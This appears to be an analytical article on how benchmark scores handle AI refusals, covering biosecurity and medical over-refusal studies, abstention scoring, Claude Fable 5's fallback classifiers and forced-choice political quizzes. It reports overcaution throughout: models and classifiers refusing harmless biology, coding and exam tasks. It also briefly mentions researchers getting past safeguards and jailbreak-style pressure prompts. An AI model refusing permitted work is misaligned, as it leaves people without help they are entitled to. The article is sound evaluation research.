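J doesn't show how many marks a model would lose on an exam by refusing questions. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 have fairly similar J values in the main analysis, 0.379 and 0.298, but GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4% of the benign prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 58%. Interpreting a knowledge score therefore requires the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign prompts the model refused.

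### Direct questions and concealed hazards

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a set policy on what the general public should be able to ask. Experts at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and their colleagues wrote 398 prompts that models should refuse and 144 that they should answer. The prompts are not matched in sets, so the comparison is less controlled than in RefusalBench, but they cover a much wider range of biology.

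Across 52 models, refusals of dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over-refusal was far less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%. The harmless prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused were mostly on themes close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes such refusals as errors of judgement "at the edge of risk" rather than blanket refusals of biology.

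Some models refused far more often in RefusalBench than in BioTIER. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but only about 2% or less of BioTIER's harmless ones. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this gap. RefusalBench's prompts request detailed design methods, while BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual, like exam questions. Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain, since it refused 95% of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench but less than 30% of the dangerous ones in BioTIER. Weidener and colleagues used intermediary services to reach models from companies other than Anthropic, and an intermediary's filter could have added refusals, but neither study tested this.

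Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions, not only requests for practical help, more often than other companies' models did. Anthropic's models could therefore lose more marks than their rivals on a test of textbook knowledge.

Refusal rates can also change within weeks. The researchers tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter, while none had in May. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same. Refusal rates on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points, so these shifts may have had little effect on ordinary exam scores. Developers have also begun to publish such figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives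 a refusal rate of 64.6% on the dangerous prompts for its developer's model, which placed it second of 13.

LatchBio's benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), tests whether agents notice danger that isn't obvious from a task's wording. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like real research but contain a hazard. Each of the 16 entries combined a model with the software that ran it as an agent. The entries refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every entry refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, and so would have a negative J.

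Most of these refusals came from filters. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could respond, and the model itself refused only 4%. LatchBio also asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught slightly more of the hazards, between 14.5% and 19.6% compared with 13%. The filters still blocked so many tasks that few of the models' own decisions were left to study.

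### Medical questions that models almost always answer

Safety refusals have almost no effect on some medical tests. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counted explicit refusals among 3,600 written answers from each of four models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. None of the four refused a question in English. GPT-5.4 refused only two questions, so the way refusals are scored could change its score by at most about 0.06 percentage points.

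*HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so it would have missed vague answers that avoided the question. It also didn't report refusal rates for the two Claude models it tested on multiple-choice questions, so its figures are consistent with the much higher rate that Okonkwo and colleagues found for Claude Fable 5 on MedQA. One company's models can refuse almost no questions on a medical benchmark while another's refuse a sixth of them.

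### Tests that reward abstention

A knowledge test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and a wrong answer doesn't lower the score. To give models a reason not to guess, some evaluators record abstentions, in which a model doesn't attempt an answer, separately from errors.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, is a prominent example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it is unsure of. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists the share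 of replies given each mark, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the F-score.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also subtracts marks for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number that are partially correct and a the number of abstentions. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect one loses a point, and an abstention earns nothing. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

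The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and keeps the same approach. It calls the main result the Net Score and states that it has "no penalty for refusing to answer". The firm also publishes accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, i/(i + p + a), which is wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct. The leading Net Score is now 67, so a model that refused everything would no longer rank near the top.

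These rules suit a model that declines to answer when it is unsure, but they don't distinguish it from a model that a safety filter has blocked. Under the original instructions, the AI grader marks a question as not attempted when the model "refuses, omits, or explicitly states it does not know the answer", and the model scores zero for that question in either case.

The effect on the total depends on what the model would otherwise have answered. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and says "I don't know" to ten. A safety filter then blocks ten of the questions it had attempted:

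| Situation | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Net Score | Hallucination rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 63 |
| Filter blocks ten right answers | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 56 |
| Filter blocks ten wrong answers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 67 |

Blocking answers changes the scores without changing the model itself. Blocking right answers lowers the Net Score by ten points, but it also lowers the hallucination rate because the refusals enlarge the denominator. Blocking wrong answers raises the Net Score by ten points, the same gain as if the model had declined ten more questions because it lacked the knowledge to answer them.

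The two effects can partly cancel in a combined ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Without the filter, the model in the example earns 6 points for accuracy and 1.25 for avoiding hallucinations, for a total of 7.25. If the filter blocks ten right answers, the model earns 5 points for accuracy and 2 for avoiding hallucinations, so it loses a sixth of its correct answers but its total falls by only a quarter of a point, to 7. If the filter blocks ten wrong answers instead, the total rises to 8.5.

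Artificial Analysis says that questions blocked by every available API may lower a model's scores, but not materially. It used a fallback model instead of the abstention rule for the 9% of AA-Omniscience questions on which Claude Fable 5's safety filters intervened (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by discouraging admissions of ignorance. *SimpleQA Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes adding a prompt to a revised version of SimpleQA. The prompt begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a best guess. A model that still doesn't answer is more likely to be refusing for a reason other than ignorance, though the prompt also removes the test's reward for admitting uncertainty. Evaluators can also record why each answer is missing. The judges in RefusalBench chose from 16 reasons, including separate labels for safety policy and for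 a model's claim that it can't do the task. With similar labels, a knowledge test could still reward admissions of ignorance and report safety refusals separately.

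## One model, several scores: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software.

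Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's replies to train a competing model). Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it had also designed the system to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. A science exam would therefore trigger the classifiers far more often than an average session.

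The responses evaluators received depended on how they accessed the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results and accompanied the release, explains that the API used the fallback only if the programmer had opted in. Some other interfaces used it automatically, and nobody could turn it off. The card also lists a classifier for work on frontier AI development. This classifier replaced a covert restriction, which Anthropic abandoned the day after the launch, according to Goldman (2026).

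### Three days in June, and the return

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

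The June scores therefore apply to a service that the public could use for three days. Anthropic changed the service again on August 7. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and the rest went to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November.

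| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 released, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| June 12 | Access suspended for all users |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a further cybersecurity classifier |
| August 7 | Biology fallbacks cut by about 85%, fallback now to Opus 5 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 released |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 released |

### How evaluators scored the June version

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback on, and published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index. That put the model first, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from any other company. The fallback ran in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

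*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both the blended and the refusals-as-failures scores that Vals AI published. On GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Fable 5 ranked either second or 94th, its blended score was 93.18% and its refusals-as-failures score was 55.56%. On the overall Vals Index, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days.

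Anthropic's table of results listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately and counted fallback answers in Fable 5's scores. The safeguards made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out coding tasks through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. About 21% of Fable 5's attempts had switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%, so the safeguards removed 3.7 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over it.

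Anthropic published only Mythos 5's score for several other tests. One was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools.

| Evaluator | Test | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index | Blended | 64.9 |
| Vals AI | GPQA Diamond | Blended | 93.18% |
| Vals AI | GPQA Diamond | Refusals-as-failures | 55.56% |
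| Vals AI | Vals Index | Blended | 75.14% |
| Vals AI | Vals Index | Refusals-as-failures | 74.92% |
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mythos 5, fewer safeguards | 88.0% |
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5, blended | 84.3% |
| ARC Prize Foundation | ARC-AGI | Not tested | None |

### Separating the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone

Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents on long tasks, splits its results by which model did the work. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, which could switch to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the reply, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Fable 5 had completed alone.

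On those tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Where the safeguards had diverted the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all tasks, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

GPT-5.5's pass rate was almost the same on the tasks that were not diverted as on the whole test, so the diverted tasks were probably no harder. Fable 5's lower pass rate on the diverted tasks is more likely due to the weaker model that took over. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead even on the tasks that were not diverted, which a single blended score could not have shown.

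The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but this doesn't fit the other published figures. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were in the diverted group. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

### What the GPQA Diamond scores imply

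Because Vals AI published two scores for the same test, we can estimate how many questions Fable 5 refused. If only refused questions went to Opus 4.8, the earlier formulas, with refusal rate r, Fable 5's accuracy a and fallback accuracy f, give:

(1 − r)a + rf = 93.18%

(1 − r)a = 55.56%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives rf = 37.62%, the share of the whole test that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 received only the questions that Fable 5 refused, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.56% of the test itself, so it refused at most the other 44.4%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Fable 5 refused between about 75 and 88 of them.

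The same equations give a minimum accuracy for each model on the questions it answered. If Fable 5 refused 37.6% of the questions, it answered 62.38 of every 100 and got 55.56 of those right, or 89%. If it refused more, its accuracy was higher. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.8 got at least 84.6% of the refused questions right.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, which narrows the estimate further. If Fable 5 was equally accurate on the questions it answered, it refused about 41% of the test, or 81 questions, and Opus 4.8 got about 92% of those right. This assumes that the refused questions were about as hard for the model as the others, and the scores alone aren't enough to check this.

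The blended score was within a point of Mythos 5's, although Fable 5 had probably answered only about three-fifths of the questions. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is nearly as good at this test. Anthropic calls GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that leading models now score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. On a saturated test, refusals have almost no effect on the score if a strong fallback model answers instead, but counting them as failures lowers the score by nearly one point for each 1% of questions refused. Fable 5's drop to 94th place therefore reflects how often it refused, and neither score is much use for comparing its scientific knowledge with that of its rivals.

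### Which exam questions the classifiers blocked

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small experiment with the original model, indicates which kinds of question were affected. It used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a long-established general knowledge test, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of them. The safeguards on Fable 5 blocked 43, or 36%:

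| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The experiment's write-up emphasizes that the classifier blocked more questions in high-school biology than in virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a difference of four could be chance. The difference between the life sciences and the other subjects is much too large to be chance.

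The zero for computer security is more surprising, since Vals AI had found refusals especially common on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The cybersecurity classifier may flag practical work with code but not textbook questions about concepts. If so, cybersecurity refusals would mostly lower Fable 5's scores on coding and agent tests, while biology and chemistry refusals would lower its exam scores.

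### The lead on Humanity's Last Exam

Artificial Analysis reported a blended score of 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, with 9% of questions falling back to Opus 4.8. Only this score is available, so the score with refusals counted as failures has to be estimated. In percentage points, it is 53 − 9f, where f is the fraction of diverted questions that Opus 4.8 got right. It therefore lies between 44%, if Opus 4.8 got them all right, and 53%, if it got them all wrong.

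Opus 4.8 scored about 46% when it took the whole test alone, a little over seven points below Fable 5. Counting refusals as failures would erase Fable 5's lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered more than about 78% of the diverted questions correctly. That seems unlikely for a model that got fewer than half the questions right overall, although the published figures don't rule it out. If Opus 4.8 got 46% of the diverted questions right, Fable 5 would score about 49% with refusals counted as failures, still three points ahead.

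The blended score allows a better comparison for this pair of models. Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions in both runs, as the fallback in Fable 5's run and as the tested model in its own, so the results on those questions should differ only by chance. Nearly all of the seven-point gap must then come from the 91% of questions that Fable 5 answered itself, where it led by about 7.7 points (7 divided by 0.91).

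This calculation works only because the rival and the fallback are the same model. In a comparison with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 would still answer the diverted questions, so the result would depend partly on whether Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 was better at biology and chemistry.

### Why the overall index barely moved

Vals AI's two scores for GPQA Diamond were 37.62 points apart, but its two scores for the Vals Index were only 0.22 points apart. An index of this kind is an average of several tests, some of which may count for more than others. Counting refusals as failures lowers the index by the sum, over all its tests, of

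weight × r × f

A test with many refusals can therefore have little effect on the index if its weight is small.

GPQA Diamond can't have made up more than about 0.6% of the Vals Index, and its weight may have been zero. If it had made up just 1%, its fall alone would have lowered the index by 0.38 points, which is more than the whole change. The stable score shows that Fable 5 seldom needed help with the tasks in the index, but it is almost no evidence about refusals in science.

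Other indexes include more science. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combined ten tests in June, and most of the fallbacks came from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted tests, and a model refuses 41% of the questions on one test and none on the others. If a fallback gets 92% of the refused questions right, counting the refusals as failures would lower that test's score by about 38 points and the index by 3.8. That would erase most of a five-point lead. The blended score of 64.9 alone doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 if Artificial Analysis had counted refusals as failures.

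### When the safeguards block every task

In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Attackers also study compiled programs, and Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier covered this kind of work. The Batch's article shows a fallback rate of 100%.

Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 for this reason. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many rounds of work it had, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%. An evaluator could defensibly give Fable 5 a zero, since it completed no tasks. A blended score would be around 79% to 88%, but none of the work would be Fable 5's. An answered-only score can't be calculated because there are no answers to average.

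Websites that collect scores from other sources can lose these distinctions. AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as tied for first at 87.6%. But the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 still hands work on compiled programs to Opus 4.8. Two systems that use different models for the same tasks are unlikely to get identical scores, so the 87.6% is probably the score of Mythos 5.1 and not of the public model.

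### A ten-point drop after the return

Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran Fable 5 on its software engineering test, APEX-SWE, in June and again after the model returned in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives a score of 54.8% for the second run, about ten points lower than the first. Fable 5 still came first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

Almost all of the loss came from one half of the test:

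| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

In the observability tasks, a model has to find faults using records like those that running software produces. APEX-Agents covers professional services work and involves much less debugging. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, and the pattern supports this, since Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless debugging requests. However, Mercor did not say how many tasks fell back, so readers can't use its figures to separate the classifier's effect from that of any other change to the service.

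Scores on other tests rose over the summer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 53% in June. The August update may explain some of the increase, because it reduced biology fallbacks and replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model. Ordinary variation between runs could also have contributed. If a leaderboard lists only "Claude Fable 5", readers can't tell which of these services was tested.

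### Fable 5.1 and the return of dual scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the classifiers released with the model blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives two scores for several tests, but it also reports how many tasks a fallback model helped with, so readers can calculate the answered-only score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The blended score of 85.02% corresponds to 227 passes, and the refusals-as-failures score of 79.03% corresponds to 211, so 16 of the 23 assisted tasks passed. Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the 244 tasks it did alone, for an answered-only score of 86.5%.

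The effect was much larger on SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering, which is the work of keeping online services running:

| Test | Assisted by a fallback | Refusals-as-failures | Blended | Answered-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

The three SRE Bench scores come from the same run, but the highest is almost four times the lowest. The answered-only score of 41.8% comes from only 67 tasks, which may have been easier than the rest. If Fable 5.1 had done all 262 tasks itself, it could have passed between 10.7% and 85.1% of them. The Vals Index again changed little, from 67.87% to 66.85%.

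Artificial Analysis kept using its blended score and gave Fable 5.1 a 66 on the Intelligence Index. It reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens, the units of text a model generates. This can't be compared with the 8% it reported in June, which was a share of tasks. A short exam answer and a coding task each count as one task, though the coding task can take many thousands more tokens.

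Artificial Analysis and Vals AI also reported different blended scores for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 91.4% and 85.0% respectively. This 6.4-point gap is slightly larger than the six-point gap between Vals AI's own two scores, so differences in how evaluators run a test can matter as much as how they treat refusals.

### What the safeguards cost in Anthropic's own results

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it published a comparison of the model with its usual safeguards and the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which contains 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. According to a footnote quoted by paddo, the gap came from tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards had intervened.

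In paddo's view, the five points are lost on work that has nothing to do with cyberattacks. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the loss is less certain than it looks, because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so a gap of 5.1 could be partly chance.

Anthropic's scoring rule also varied between tests. In June, its Fable 5 scores included the work of the fallback model. In September, on the computer-use test OSWorld and the office-work test AutomationBench, it gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. A reader who compares Fable 5's AutomationBench scores from the two dates could mistake the change in scoring for a change in ability.

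Fallbacks also affected security tests. In one test, an automated attacker tried to trick the system into following malicious instructions. The safeguards sent 64% of requests to a weaker model, and according to paddo, every successful attack was on a request that the weaker model answered. None succeeded in the 2,826 replies that Fable 5.1 gave itself. A score that combines both models' replies can therefore make a system look less secure than its main model. The result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Anthropic likewise found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 did alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

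### The same model in two testing programs

Professional biology remained largely blocked. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times across its biology benchmarks without a fallback. On TxBench-PP, a test of drug research, the model answered only seven of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily compare the abilities of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, because so few tasks remained and they differed in difficulty.

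Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on how viruses escape immunity, but never refused tasks on common laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. It also refused some tasks with no obvious danger, such as assessing how a person's genes affect their response to a drug.

The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and runs its commands. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator's choice of harness could therefore favour one model over the other, even with the same questions and scoring rule.

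Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically once it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. A task can be partly complete by then, but counting refusals as failures gives it the same score as a task the model never began.

### Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 is set up like its predecessors. It shares a model with Mythos 5.2 and adds safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. The firm labels the entry "Max, Default Fallback", meaning that the model ran at its highest effort setting and that another model may have supplied some of the answers.

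The label doesn't make the score comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, Fable 5.1 a 66 in September and Fable 5.2 a 65 in November, but it changed the tests in the index each time, so the similar scores don't show that the models barely improved. On September's version, Fable 5 scored 62, four points below Fable 5.1. November's version has nine tests and no longer includes GPQA, one of the tests on which Fable 5 had most often needed its fallback.

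## What models do when asked for an opinion

Many tests of AI models' values reuse questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex, including "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent answers "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" to each. The website then uses a weighted sum of the answers to place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

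An evaluator gives a model the quiz by writing an opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition?", followed by a proposition and the four options. A program matches each reply to an option, and the evaluator scores the choices as if a person had made them.

The quiz has no neutral option, so it works only if the respondent takes a side on every proposition. Many chatbots avoid this because their developers trained them to. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". Users seem to like neutrality too. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and his coauthors found that people rated a model's answers as less biased and of higher quality when the prompt told it to be neutral. A model that gives the arguments for and against "the rich are too highly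 taxed" is doing what its developer wanted, but the quiz can't score its reply.

### Ten models with no pressure to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured how often this happens. They reviewed 12 earlier papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that ten used prompts meant to force a choice. They then gave the test to ten models without forcing a choice: two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Zephyr 7B, which is based on Mistral.

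A valid answer had to choose exactly one of the four options. The two Mistral versions gave valid answers to 75.8% and 71.0% of the propositions, and the Llama 2 models to between 6.5% and 45.2%. Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers, and the newer GPT-3.5 gave one. All 12 earlier papers had tested some version of GPT-3.5, so most of what they reported about its politics probably depended on the forcing prompt.

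The researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. Only six were refusals. Another 63 argued both sides of the proposition, 22 argued for one side, and the rest did none of these. In 95 of the 100, the model said it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI.

Since 95 replies disclaimed having an opinion and 22 argued for one side, at least 17 did both. A disclaimer is therefore poor evidence that a reply is neutral. The count of six refusals is uncertain, because the two people labelling the replies initially disagreed about whether ten of them were refusals. But on any reasonable count, most of the models' non-answers were attempts to discuss the question, which an evaluator searching only for refusals would have missed.

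### Five levels of pressure

Röttger and colleagues next tested whether firmer instructions would produce valid answers. They used five levels of pressure:

1. No extra instruction.
2. An instruction to answer only with the option's label.
3. The same instruction, plus a statement that the model has to pick one of the four options.
4. A further warning that the user will otherwise lose their job.
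5. A further warning that the user's grandmother will also die.

The threats imitate jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same words had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Valid answers at level 1 | Effect of levels 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, both versions | None | Few or no valid answers at any level |
| GPT-3.5, both versions | None or one | At least 80.6% valid |
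| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied at levels 2 and 3, stopped complying at 4 and 5 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Complied most at level 2 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Complied most at level 2 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid at every level |

Prompts that pushed harder for an answer did not always get more answers. An evaluator who chose level 4 would have gotten every answer from one Mistral model, lost most of Llama 2's, and learned almost nothing about GPT-4. The choice of prompt therefore partly determines which models appear in the comparison.

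### Does a forced answer reveal a hidden view?

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced, its choice doesn't justify conclusions about the model, because it would not have chosen by default. Some earlier papers instead treated forcing as a way to uncover biases that would otherwise not appear in a model's replies.

If forced answers reveal a settled view, they should stay about the same when the wording changes slightly. Röttger and colleagues tested this with ten versions of the opening question that meant nearly the same thing. They used the newer GPT-3.5 and the older Mistral, the two models that had answered most reliably when pressed. On the economic scale, where lower numbers are further left, Mistral scored −3.6 when asked for its "perspective" on each proposition and −6.0 when asked how it "perceives" each one. For each model, the two most distant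 results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same quiz in 2020.

When the wording changed, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. Both models still landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time. Their general direction on the forced quiz was therefore fairly stable, but their exact positions, which a ranking depends on, were unreliable.

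Other forced tests have had similar faults. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a study that compared ChatGPT's own answers with the positions ChatGPT attributed to an average Democrat and an average Republican. Colin Fraser found that reversing the order of the two parties made ChatGPT's "opinions" agree with the Republican's most of the time.

A model with a settled view should also express it when writing at length. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-way change suggests that the format affected the answers, perhaps because the models tended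 to agree with whatever statement they had to rate.

On economic propositions, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were towards the right, so the multiple-choice quiz made both models look further left than their writing did. However, the writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment did not show what they would have written if free to stay neutral.

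More recent evidence from ordinary users' accounts shows that ChatGPT rarely takes a side by default. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports an audit in which 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of past conversations switched on and off, just before the midterm elections. AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whereas a forced-choice test would have pressed ChatGPT to name a candidate every time.

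With memory on, though, the answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference seemed to be in what they emphasised. The multiple-choice quiz would miss this kind of slant because it treats a reply that doesn't choose an option as invalid.

### The case for forcing an answer

The main defence of forced choice is that every model answers under the same condition, with a shared set of options, so an evaluator can compare the answers directly. If one model writes an essay and another picks "agree", the evaluator has to interpret the essay first, and that interpretation may introduce its own bias.

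Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, make a related argument for using an established questionnaire. Evaluators who write their own questions may build their assumptions into the wording and then find what they expected. Fixing the questions, options and scoring rules in advance reduces that risk. Sharma and colleagues concede that the forced-choice format is unlike real conversations, and they limit their conclusions to how models complete the questionnaire.

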